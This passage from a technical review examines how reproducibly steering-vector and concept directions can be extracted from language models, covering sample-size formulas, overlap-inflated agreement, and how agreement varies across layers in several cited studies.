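A second caution is that when a pilot's agreement c is near zero, a small error in c produces a huge error in κ. Said and colleagues repeated the selection and measurement for the E2B version of Gemma 4 in Yoruba on different divisions of the topics, and agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 would take a projected 1,500 pairs based on the top of that range and about 5,000 based on the main result of 0.101, while a negative value gives no estimate. A pilot like this shows that 30 pairs are far too few, but the researcher can't use it to work out how many would be enough. The sensible response is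 to double the number of pairs in the pilot and measure again.

κ also depends on the layer, so the estimate from one layer may be badly off at another.

### Testing the formula on 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues provide the best test, because they measured agreement at several sample sizes for all 1,036 of their concepts, each with 1,000 stories per side. They extracted vectors from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but measured how agreement grows with sample size in only three of these six models, at one layer each: layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, 22 of 42 in Gemma and 14 of 32 in Llama. At these layers, vectors from 128 stories per side classified unseen stories best. The results therefore apply to good middle layers, and we can't tell from them whether another layer would have needed fewer stories.

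The researchers sampled stories in two ways. In the first, they drew the concept stories and the opposite stories independently, with 8 to 128 stories per side. In the second, they kept every story with its matched opposite, in sets of 250 pairs or halves of 500. The table gives the median agreement across concepts, and each range covers the three models.

| Sampling | Measured c at the smaller size | Implied κ | Predicted c at the larger size | Measured c at the larger size |
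|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides drawn independently, 8 then 128 stories | 0.39–0.47 | 9.0–12.5 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Matched pairs, 250 then 500 | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3.0 | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |

The values of κ and the predictions come from applying the formula to the paper's figures and are not in the paper. The first row is the harder test because the sample grows sixteenfold and the cosine more than doubles. The second row checks little more than whether the gap between the cosine and 1 halves when the sample doubles, and with cosines this close to 1, rounding could hide a modest departure from the prediction.

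At the middle of each range, κ is about 10.6 without matching and 2.8 with it, so matching removes nearly three quarters of the noise variance. An agreement of 0.95 would take about 200 stories per side with independent draws, but only about 53 matched pairs. Matched pairs are easy to produce when a language model writes the stories, because it can write both stories in a pair from the same setup. Researchers who collect existing texts will often have no pairs, so they will probably need more texts.

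The noise model also helps explain why vectors from only 8 stories per side classified well despite their low agreement. Such a vector typically has a cosine of about √0.43 = 0.66 with the true mean direction, so it captures about two thirds of the separation between the sides. By 128 stories, the vectors ranked 98.5 to 99.7% of pairs correctly, so more stories could hardly improve that score, but the cosine between runs still had room to rise.

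### Concepts that need more examples

Vectors for some concepts agree better than vectors for others, which the medians don't show. Scherbakov and colleagues found that ranking concepts by this agreement gives a similar order in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between models. Changing the prompt format also left the order mostly intact, with correlations of at least 0.87.

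All five contrasts about uniformity and diversity and all five about leadership archetypes were in the fastest third in every model. All six about honour and shame were in the slowest third, along with at least six of the seven about classical moral dilemmas. Four contrasts that matter to safety researchers were in the slowest 5% in every model: egoism and altruism, truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, and goal alignment and goal misgeneralisation (where a model competently pursues a goal other than the intended one). A researcher who chooses the number of examples based on the median concept may therefore collect too few for a lying vector. If the κ for lying were ten times the median, about 28, then 250 matched pairs would still give 0.90, but 50 would give only 0.64.

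The words in the stories predict much of the ordering of concepts. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues measured how similar the word frequencies were on the two sides. The more similar they were, the less the vectors agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 in magnitude. This similarity alone separated the 52 slowest concepts from the 52 fastest almost perfectly. It also did better than a predictor built from the model's embedding-layer vectors, which reached 0.47 to 0.53. Story length and how often a story named its own side hardly mattered.

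This correlation makes sense in terms of κ. A story about a lie and one about the truth can use nearly the same vocabulary and differ only in whether a statement matches the facts. The mean difference μ is then probably short, so the same amount of noise gives a larger κ. But where the two sides use different words, the vector may be reproducible partly because it encodes vocabulary, and fast convergence would then not indicate a cleaner concept.

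Word counts are a good first check when planning, since they don't require a model. The next easiest check is a pilot with 8 stories per side. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the classification accuracy of vectors from such pilots ranked concepts in a similar order to agreement between runs at 250 pairs, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. The correlations were lower with larger samples, falling to between 0.49 and 0.66 at 128 stories, because almost every concept then had nearly perfect accuracy.

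### Agreement that comes from shared examples

The formula holds only when the runs share no examples. Any shared examples add the same noise to both vectors, which raises the measured agreement.

Suppose each of two runs draws n pairs at random from the same pool of M. On average they have n²/M pairs in common, and the expected cosine becomes

(1 + κ/M) / (1 + κ/n)

If the data contain no concept, κ is infinite and the expression reduces to n/M, the fraction f of the pool in each subset. Directions computed from two random subsets of 400 from the same 500 pairs therefore have a cosine of about 0.8 even if the labels are meaningless.

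Bootstrap resamples have a similar problem. Each one draws M pairs with replacement from the pool of M, so some pairs repeat and others are missing. The repeats double the noise variance relative to using every pair once, but the noise variance that two resamples share stays the same, so their noise has a cosine of one half.

| What is compared | Cosine with no concept in the data |
|---|---|
| Two disjoint sets | 0 |
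| Two random subsets, each a fraction f of the pool | f |
| A random subset, a fraction f of the pool, and the whole pool | √f |
| Two bootstrap resamples | 0.5 |
| A bootstrap resample and the whole pool | 0.71 |

The last row applies to the resampled directions in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, where noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.7.

Joschka Braun's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests how many pairs a stable vector needs, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then computed vectors from random subsets of 15, 30 and so on up to 150 of those pairs, with 25 draws at each size. In most datasets, the mean cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150,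 though the overlap between the subsets and the reference set can raise these values considerably. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and uses 250 to be safe.

Because each subset is part of the reference, the expected cosine between them is

√[ (1 + κ/M) / (1 + κ/n) ]

With n = 100 and M = 500, a cosine of 0.90 implies κ ≈ 31, so two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have an agreement of 100/131 ≈ 0.76. Likewise, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies an agreement of about 0.86 between two vectors from separate sets of that size. To reach an agreement of 0.95, a dataset exactly at either threshold would need roughly 460 to 590 pairs per run, about twice the default of 250. Many of the 36 datasets were above the thresholds and would need fewer.

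The thesis doesn't include these conversions, and they don't contradict its measurements. But its figure of 0.95 at 150 pairs isn't the agreement to expect from a colleague who collects 150 new pairs. Braun also found that vectors converged faster in datasets where steering worked better.

The overlap has little effect when the subsets are small compared with the pool. If Scherbakov and colleagues had drawn their samples of 128 stories separately and at random from the same 1,000, chance overlap would have added only about 0.01 to the agreement.

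Shuffling the labels can reveal the inflation if the researcher shuffles once across the whole pool before drawing the subsets. A pair that occurs in both subsets then has the same sign in both, as it does with the real labels, so the null baseline rises to about f. Shuffling separately within each subset gives a baseline near zero, which hides the inflation.

Two collections can also share noise even if they have no texts in common. Said and colleagues compared vectors from Hausa and Yoruba messages by native writers with vectors from the same messages after machine translation into English and back. The median cosine was 0.756, compared with 0.338 for human translations of English messages and 0.398 for machine translations of them. They also calculated that two sources with the same true direction and independent noise should have a cosine of √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the agreements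 for the two full samples. The noise model gives the same formula. All fifteen comparisons with back-translated text exceeded this value. Because the back-translations were made from the sentences they were compared with, Said and colleagues don't count the high cosines as independent confirmation of the direction. Paraphrases written by a language model would presumably inflate agreement in the same way, so a paraphrase should go in the same set as its original.

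### A theorem for classifier-based vectors

The noise model covers differences in means, where the algebra is simple. For vectors from trained classifiers, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a related result. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and describes what happens when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random examples, N, grows without limit. Its four conditions are:

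- The random examples surround the mean of the concept examples, so that a minimum share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's intercept falls in step with the growing imbalance between the two classes, so that N times its exponential approaches a constant.
- The weight vector β converges to a fixed limit, β∞.
- The random activations have light tails, meaning that extreme values are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite.

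Under these conditions, √N(β − β∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. With a further technical condition, the variance of the vector, summed over its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts it to a tenth. Much of this result depends on the third condition, which assumes that there is a fixed direction to converge to; the theorem then gives the rate of convergence.

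For a difference in means, the variance is exactly the total variance of the random activations divided by N, with no need for the normal approximation. This is the same 1/n scaling as in the noise model, where c falls short of 1 by about κ/n once n is much larger than κ.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked the rate with N between 10 and 300, training 50 vectors at each size and repeating the procedure ten times. They covered image, tabular, text and combined image–text models, including the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct at two layers. In all of them, the variance fell roughly as 1/N. The layer, the optimiser and the strength of the penalty mainly changed the constant multiplying 1/N, so a sample size that is large enough at one layer may not be enough at another. On the tabular data, the difference in means had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time.

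The theorem leaves out the noise from the concept examples, because these stay the same in every run. This matters in practice because a concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples on average. In the noise model, the concept examples and the other examples contribute noise separately, so adding more of one kind helps only until the noise from the other kind dominates. Suppose κ = 10.6 with independent draws, and each kind contributes half. With 50 concept examples and an unlimited number of others, only the concept examples would add noise, and two runs with new concept examples would agree at 1/(1 + 5.3/50) ≈ 0.90. Runs that reuse the same concept examples, as those of Nicolson and colleagues did, would agree almost perfectly.

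A score computed from a stable vector can still be unstable. Concept activation vectors were originally used to calculate, for a class such as "zebra", the share of its images whose class score would rise if the activation moved along the concept vector. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling after an initial drop, even though the variance of the vector kept shrinking. They attribute this to images whose class score has a sensitivity to the concept vector at or near zero. A tiny change in the vector flips the sign of that sensitivity, and the share depends only on signs. If an image's sensitivity is exactly zero in the limit, its sign keeps flipping however large N becomes.

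To get a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Steering needs a stable vector instead, so for that they recommend putting as many examples as possible into one difference in means.

### When more examples of the same kind stop helping

All these calculations assume that future examples come from the same population as the present ones. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this assumption by computing a vector from all but one language or genre and comparing it with the vector from the one they left out. The median cosine was 0.947 to 0.959 for languages and 0.914 to 0.920 for genres. With a κ of about 2.8, sampling noise alone would have kept both at 0.98 or higher. Most of the shortfall therefore reflects real differences in μ between languages and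 between genres. Changing the story-writing model similarly lowered the cosine to about 0.87.

The noise model can include this. If each run covers G groups, such as genres, with n pairs in total, then

c ≈ 1 / (1 + κ_g/G + κ/n)

where κ_g is the variance of the mean difference between groups, divided by ‖μ‖². The genre results imply a κ_g of about 0.14, if the ten genres are something like a random sample of those a user might meet. Two vectors that each came from a single, different genre could then never agree much above 0.88, however many stories went into them. With ten new genres per run and only 100 pairs in all, the expected agreement is about 0.96.

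## Which layers give the most reproducible directions

The middle-layer hypothesis is that run-to-run agreement is higher in the middle third of a model's layers than in the first or last third, when the model, concept, extraction method and number of examples are held fixed. This means that agreement rises after the early layers and falls again before the output, though either could be true without the other. The published evidence gives some support to the rise and almost none to the fall.

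### What a proper test needs

A proper test needs a full layer profile, with a confidence interval and a null baseline at each layer. The comparison between layers should be paired, as in the worked example for layers 16 and 28. The researcher averages c over the layers in each third and takes two differences:

D(early) = c(middle third) − c(first third)

D(late) = c(middle third) − c(last third)

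If the hypothesis is correct, both differences should be positive, and the jackknife gives an interval for each. Finding the single best layer in the middle third is much weaker evidence, because this would happen by chance about a third of the time even if agreement were the same at every layer.

With a very large sample, c is close to 1 at almost every layer, so it hardly differs between layers. The noise ratio κ is therefore better for comparing them.

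Nobody seems to have published a profile of this kind for ordinary re-extraction, though one could be in an appendix or a code repository. Partial profiles exist, and two are informative.

### A refusal direction at six depths

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) wanted to know whether compressing a model's weights changes its refusal direction, which required knowing how much two estimates of the direction differ when the model stays the same. Varshney took 256 harmful requests from one public collection and 256 harmless instructions from another, and split them into two halves, each with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Varshney then computed a difference-in-means vector from each half at six layers of the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The cosine between the two vectors at each layer measures how well the direction reproduces under ordinary re-extraction.

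| Layer | Depth | Measured c, 128 prompts per side | Implied κ | Predicted c, 8 prompts per side | Prompts per side for c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.981 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 48 |
| 8 | 29% | 0.980 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 12 | 43% | 0.979 | 2.7 | 0.74 | 52 |
| 16 | 57% | 0.994 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 15 |
| 20 | 71% | 0.994 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 16 |
| 24 | 86% | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 18 |

The last three columns are not in the paper. They come from applying the noise model, c ≈ 1/(1 + κ/n), to the measured agreement. (Varshney also uses the letter κ, but for a quantity that goes up as the noise goes down.)

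The measured agreement looks nearly flat across layers, but κ falls by a factor of about 3.5 between layers 12 and 16. With 8 prompts per side, agreement would be 0.74 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 16. The shape is a step, not the hump that the hypothesis predicts. The middle third of this model runs roughly from layer 10 to layer 18, so it includes both layer 12, the least reproducible of the six measured layers, and layer 16, the most reproducible. On average, the two layers from the last third do better than the two from the middle. Agreement drops only slightly after layer 16, but Varshney has no measurements from the last four layers, where a larger drop could still occur.

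The paper gives no interval for individual layers. In a separate test with 89 prompts per side, on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the cosine between random halves had a standard deviation of about 0.005. The 0.015 step is three times that, so it is probably real. The differences of about 0.001 between the other neighbouring rows may well be noise.

The choice of texts is a more serious problem. Harmful requests and everyday instructions from different collections differ in topic, vocabulary and style, as well as in whether the model would refuse. Even at the noisiest layer, κ is about 2.7, compared with roughly 10.6 for Scherbakov and colleagues' median concept when they drew the stories for each side independently. The agreement of 0.98 at layer 4 may therefore reflect differences between the collections more than refusal.

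### Moral directions in a 16-layer model

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports reproducibility at every layer, but its runs share training pairs. The directions are the weights of linear classifiers for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, each trained on 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. Over 200 bootstrap resamples per layer, the mean cosine between the resampled direction and the direction from all 32 pairs was between 0.74 and 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15.

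The paper counts anything above 0.8 as stable, so at face value the directions settle about a third of the way through the model and stay settled to the end. But noise alone would give about 0.71 in this design. In the noise model, with M pairs in the pool, the expected cosine is

√[ (1 + κ/M) / (1 + 2κ/M) ]

Solving this for κ/M converts the cosines into the agreement expected between separate samples. A cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.17 between vectors from two disjoint sets of 32 pairs, and 0.80 corresponds to about 0.44. The early layers are therefore much less reproducible than their cosines suggest, and the threshold for stability is rather low. The conversion is rough because it assumes that classifier weights behave like differences in means, and these classifiers had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training texts.

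The refusal and moral profiles both rise with depth, and neither shows a clear fall near the output. But they differ in model, concept, method and sample size, so we can't conclude much from one rising at 38% of the depth and the other at around 50%.

### Averages over layers and measurements at one layer

*CircuitSteer* reports a "per-layer cosine 0.90–0.97" between vectors from two resamples of the examples. Judging by the accompanying table, these are probably the averages over layers for toxicity and sycophancy rather than the range across layers, so they don't give a third profile. The method uses layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. The toxicity average of 0.898 could come from four layers with equal cosines, or from cosines of 0.99 at three layers and 0.62 at the fourth.

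The way *CircuitSteer* builds its vectors also limits what such a profile could show. Each vector is an average of directions from a fixed dictionary, so the examples only affect which directions enter the average. The two resamples for toxicity shared 86% of the features that either selected, and the two for sycophancy shared 62%. The noise in these vectors comes from adding and dropping whole features, whereas each extra story shifts a difference-in-means vector slightly. The cosines also depend on the experiment's design. When the researchers randomly divided the texts again and compared the new vectors with the originals, the cosines were 0.827 for toxicity and 0.767 for sycophancy.

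Other studies, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and the work of Scherbakov and colleagues, measured agreement at only one layer per model. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracts emotion directions from a speech model at layer 24, using recordings from ten speakers. Directions from separate halves of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness. The anger direction from one half was almost as close to the surprise direction from the other half, at 0.60. Plotting such results together against depth would not isolate the effect of depth, because they differ in concept, model and sample size, and each of these can change agreement by more than the middle-layer hypothesis predicts for depth.

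### Early-layer vectors that fail to align

Nguyen and colleagues report what seems to be direct evidence that very early layers give less reproducible directions. They computed hint-acknowledgement vectors from several kinds of hint and several question sets, and note that the vectors that failed to align with the others came from layers 1 to 7. In Gemma-3 12B, for example, the vectors from two question sets, selected at layers 10 and 15, had a cosine similarity of 0.78. The vector from a third set, selected at layer 3, had cosine similarities of only 0.04 and 0.15 with those two.

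These vectors come from different questions or different hints, not repeated runs, so a low cosine between them may mean that the true directions differ. They also come from different layers, because Nguyen and colleagues selected a layer for each vector separately. A vector from layer 3 could be perfectly reproducible and still point in a different direction from one from layer 15.

Their tables also contain exceptions. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for two kinds of hint, selected at layers 32 and 33, had a cosine of 0.05, so vectors from adjacent late layers can also be unaligned. In Qwen-3.5 9B, a vector from layer 3 had cosines of 0.64 and 0.55 with two vectors from layer 9. The layer 3 vector came from all the question sets pooled, which raises its similarity to vectors from the individual sets, but this is also true of the pooled vectors in the other models.

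Nguyen and colleagues also plotted how well the vectors for the four kinds of hint align at each layer when extracted from templated answers. At one layer near the middle of each model, the mean cosine was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. Comparing vectors at the same layer avoids the problem of mismatched depth. But the plot shows where different hints share a direction, and some of that similarity may be noise because all four vectors come from the same set of questions. Measuring reproducibility would require splitting the questions for one kind of hint into separate sets and extracting a vector from each.

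### Retrained dictionaries in PaliGemma 2

Reproducibility is most clearly flat across layers for a different kind of direction, the kind a sparse autoencoder learns. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of PaliGemma 2, a model that takes both images and text. Each autoencoder learns 16,384 directions for one layer. The researchers then retrained each autoencoder with a different seed and data order, keeping PaliGemma 2 frozen, and computed the cosine between each direction and its counterpart in the other run.

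| Layer (of 26) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.931 |

The values differ by at most 0.009, and the two earliest layers have the highest. If early layers generally produced less reproducible directions, we would probably see some sign of it at layer 4, which is only 15% of the way through the model.

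However, both runs started from the same dictionary, which other researchers had already trained on the underlying language model. Each direction was therefore identical in both runs before training began, and a high cosine afterwards may largely mean that training didn't move it far. Two runs that had barely learned anything would have agreed even more closely. In support of this reading, Batra and colleagues report that three quarters of the directions in their PaliGemma dictionary still had a cosine of at least 0.881 with their starting position.

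A fairer test would start the two runs from different random dictionaries, match each direction with its closest counterpart in the other run, and include late layers. Batra and colleagues tested only the eight layers with their strongest features for spatial relations, the deepest of which is 58% of the way through the model. Their results are evidence against a general rule that directions of every kind are less stable in early layers. But they are weak evidence about a difference in means, which has no random starting point and depends on a few hundred texts.

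### Rotation from layer to layer

Papers often use the language of stability to describe how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, which is a different question from how well the direction reproduces between runs. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares directions for risk-taking at different layers. The cosine is about 0.5 between directions two layers apart and near chance between directions eight layers apart. *Geometric Evolution Maps* follows directions through the range of layers in which a concept takes shape, and finds a mean cosine of 0.285 between the start and end of that range.

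Runs can agree perfectly despite this rotation. Suppose two runs both give the vector (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 18. The direction has turned by 90 degrees, but c is 1 at both layers. The frozen model applies the same rotation every time, so fast rotation doesn't by itself make a layer less reproducible.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) defines "directional stability" as the cosine between a concept's direction at one layer and its direction at the layer before. This cosine can be close to 1 even at a layer where two separate samples would give unrelated vectors. Both directions come from the same texts, and each block only adds to what is already in the residual stream, so the accidental features of those texts carry over from layer to layer along with the concept. Even vectors computed from shuffled labels would tend to resemble those at adjacent layers.

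A researcher can measure rotation without this shared noise by computing the layer 10 vector from one set of texts and the layer 18 vector from another. The noise then lowers the cosine, which can be corrected by dividing it by √(c₁₀ · c₁₈), where c₁₀ and c₁₈ are the agreements at the two layers. For example, if the measured cosine is 0.30 and the agreements are 0.5 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.30/0.63 = 0.47. The same correction applies to vectors from two sources of text, and it becomes unreliable when either agreement is close to zero.

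How fast a direction rotates between layers may depend on where in the text the researcher reads it. Most vectors in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* come from the final token of the prompt. The one method whose vectors did not rotate rapidly averages activations over the model's own responses. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged over responses, and their Gemma-3 12B vectors for two different kinds of hint had a cosine of 0.82, although one came from layer 15 and the other from layer 41. Two cases are not enough to show that averaging over responses slows the rotation, and a few large coordinates that persist through the model could produce the same result.

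Because directions rotate between layers, a vector that is reproducible at layer 16 isn't necessarily the right one for layer 18, and an error in layer numbering can look like poor reproducibility. Pushing a vector forward through the model doesn't reliably produce the right vector for a later layer either. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer, added one of them, and tracked the resulting shift in later layers. Within a few layers, the shift was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers.

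### When the profile could flatten or reverse

Even if the middle third of the layers turns out to give the most reproducible directions for a typical concept, reproducibility could vary across layers differently with other texts or token positions.

Early layers should give reproducible directions when the two sides of a contrast use different words, because the difference is already present in the embeddings and every sample of texts will contain it. Varshney's high agreement at layer 4 is what one would expect from harmful and harmless requests with different vocabularies. In an extreme case, choosing the layer by agreement alone would have selected layer 2 for the Yoruba sentiment vector, which mostly encoded text length. For a contrast such as lying and truthfulness, where both sides can use nearly the same words, agreement seems much more likely to rise with depth.

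The most reproducible layers should be later when the vector is read at the last token. Many chat formats end every prompt with the same marker, so the two sets of prompts have identical embeddings at that position and differ there only after attention brings in information from the rest of the text. An average over all tokens includes the words themselves from the start, so reproducibility should vary less across layers. This fits the English results of Said and colleagues for Gemma 4, where the selected layer was much later with the last token than with the average, although low overlap with text length also influenced the selection.

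Multiple-choice pairs read at the answer letter can give misleading agreement in the earliest layers. If the behaviour always goes with the letter A, the difference at the embedding is the same in every pair, so agreement there is exactly 1 even though the vector contains nothing about the behaviour. If the letters are random, each difference is either "A minus B" or "B minus A", so the vectors from all runs lie on a single line. The cosine between two runs is then 1 if the same letter was more often paired with the behaviour in both sets, and −1 if different letters were. Agreement in the earliest layers could therefore be high or negative by chance, and the shuffled-label baseline would be wide as a result.

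Reproducibility may fall in the last layers if the concept no longer matters for the next token. A direction for choosing between two particular words, such as "yes" and "no", could stay highly reproducible up to the last layer, while one for the tone of a whole answer might become less reproducible at an earlier layer. The refusal and moral results are not enough to test this, because Varshney's refusal profile stops at layer 24 of 28 and the figures for the moral directions show only that the late layers stayed above 0.80.

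## Why reproducibility changes with depth

Varshney's refusal direction became more reproducible about halfway through the model, and the moral directions did so about a third of the way through. The noise model narrows down the possible causes. At layer ℓ, the noise ratio is

κ(ℓ) = N(ℓ) / S(ℓ)

The signal, S(ℓ), is the squared length of the true mean difference between the two sides. The noise, N(ℓ), is the variance of single-pair differences around that mean, summed over all coordinates. With n pairs per run, the expected agreement is

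c(ℓ) ≈ S(ℓ) / (S(ℓ) + N(ℓ)/n)

If n is the same at every layer, depth can change this value only through the size of the concept difference or the variation between examples. (The noise may also spread over more or fewer dimensions at different depths, but that mainly affects how widely the cosines scatter.)

We can't tell from agreement alone whether the mean difference or the noise changed. For refusal, κ fell from 2.7 at layer 12 to 0.79 at layer 16. The mean difference could have become 1.85 times as long while the noise stayed the same, or the noise could have shrunk to 54% of its length while the mean difference stayed the same.

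### Longer activations

Each block contains an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that the MLPs' outputs grow with depth and peak in the final layers in all eleven models measured. This growth alone doesn't change agreement between runs. If every activation becomes ten times as long, S and N both become 100 times as large, and κ stays the same.

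Uneven growth can change κ. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0) and the noise has a variance of 4 in each of two coordinates, so κ = 8. Doubling both coordinates leaves κ at 8. Doubling only the first gives S = 4 and N = 16 + 4 = 20, so κ falls to 5. Doubling only the second leaves S at 1 but raises N to 20, so κ rises to 20.

A difference in scale between two models can exaggerate the difference in their robustness to noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* cites a 74-fold gap in output scale between OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, yet the average cosines between different moral directions were almost the same, at 0.22 to 0.27 and 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the layer. When noise of a fixed size was added to the activations, the smaller-scale model's classifiers failed at less than half the noise level at which the other model's did. Scaling the noise to each layer's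 activations reduced this gap from about 2.3 times to 1.2 times. A test with fixed noise could likewise make late layers seem robust only because their activations have larger norms.

### Early layers and word choice

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models to find out what different depths do. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when the first layer was removed. From these and other measurements, the researchers propose four stages: assembling word pieces into words and names, building features from context, converting those features into predictions, and sharpening the final prediction. They call this account tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy, and the largest model they tested had only 6.9 billion parameters.

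*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that the twelve models it studies assemble word pieces into words mostly in the first 6 to 30% of layers. Until this stage ends, an activation should mostly reflect the current word.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B, using 3.3 million story tokens and all 1,036 concepts. They scored how strongly each word leaned toward one side of a contrast, and correlated that score with the token's projection onto the concept vector. The correlation for the current word's score fell from 0.36 near block 1 to 0.075 at the output. This supports the idea that early directions are more lexical, although a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variance in the projections.

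In the noise model, S is therefore already large at the embedding when the two sides use different words, as they do in most of the story contrasts. Scherbakov and colleagues separated unseen English stories using word frequencies alone, with a median AUROC of 0.986 (the probability that a random concept story scores higher than a random opposite one; chance is 0.5). For example, "sorry" occurred in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. The AUROC was only 0.719 for egoism and altruism, so S should be smaller at the embedding for that contrast, and runs should agree less in early layers.

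A vector from an early layer can be reproducible even if it captures only word choice. For Hausa text in AfroLlama, with averaging over tokens, Said and colleagues' procedure selected layer 0, the embedding, where agreement on new topics was 0.430. No block has processed the text at that point, so the vector can only reflect which tokens the pleased and annoyed messages contain.

In languages whose words split into more tokens, steering vectors may become reproducible at later layers. In Said and colleagues' texts, English averaged about 1.14 tokens per word and Yoruba 2.57 to 2.95. If the model has to combine a word's tokens before the word's meaning is available, agreement should rise at later layers in Yoruba than in English. Said and colleagues report agreement only at selected layers, so their results can't test this.

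### Middle layers and context

Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between a token's projection and the polarity of the preceding words levelled off around block 12 and was 0.44 at block 22. From block 7 onward, the concept was clearest at punctuation marks, less clear at function words such as "the", and least clear at content words. A comma is neither honest nor deceptive by itself, so the signal there must come from the context.

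Context should increase S for contrasts whose two sides share a vocabulary, because the difference only exists once the model has combined the words. But context can also increase N. If a story contains a lie and a storm, attention can carry information about both to later tokens, and the information about the storm is noise for a vector meant to represent lying.

Separating two kinds of noise makes this clearer. For an average over T roughly independent tokens,

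N = B + W/T

where W is the variation between tokens within a story and B is the variation between stories that remains however long they are. Gathering context may lower W, since each token depends less on its own word, while raising B, since story-specific content reaches every token.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that S is 1 at two layers, with B = 2 and W = 200 at the early layer and B = 4 and W = 50 at the middle one. With 10 tokens, κ is 22 at the early layer and 9 at the middle one, so the middle layer is more reproducible. With 300 tokens, κ falls to 2.7 at the early layer and 4.2 at the middle one, which makes the early layer more reproducible. The layer with the highest agreement could therefore depend on text length.

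The readout test by Scherbakov and colleagues shows the same dependence on length, though for classification. With the first 64 tokens of a story, the projection onto the concept vector reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at blocks 18 to 27 of 36. With 128 tokens, it reached 0.95 at every block. This suggests that middle layers have less token-level noise relative to the concept, and that a modest amount of averaging over tokens removes much of their advantage.

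However, AUROC depends only on variation along the concept vector, while κ includes variation in every direction. If the noise has a total variance of 100 spread evenly over 100 dimensions, only 1 unit of it affects how the stories rank. A layer could halve that unit and improve classification while leaving κ almost unchanged. The readout results are therefore indirect evidence about reproducibility.

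Middle-layer vectors seem to depend on more than a few distinctive words. For ten contrasts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with generic nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors. At layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a contrast about utilitarian reasoning. Replacing 60 other words instead gave cosines of 0.98 or higher.

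The original and masked vectors come from the same stories, so shared noise raises all these cosines. The comparison with the other 60 words is therefore more informative. The test also covers only layers 18, 21 and 24. If early vectors are mainly lexical, the same replacement should change them much more than it changes the vectors at these layers.

### Late layers and the next word

Lad and colleagues place the shift toward predicting the next word about halfway through the model's layers. Neurons that raise the probability of particular next words appear there and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular words outnumber those that raise it.

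In Gemma-2-2B, concepts become detectable at earlier layers than they become readable as output words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The logit lens had zero accuracy for all five families of concepts at layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply at layers 18 to 24. But a trained nonlinear classifier identified one of these families with over 90% accuracy at layer 5.

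This is a reason to expect agreement to fall in late layers. The next word varies across tokens and stories, so late activations should contain more variation unrelated to the concept, which would increase N. S might also increase if the concept affects which words come next. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between a token's projection and the polarity of later words rose from about zero to 0.14 at block 22 and 0.21 at block 32.

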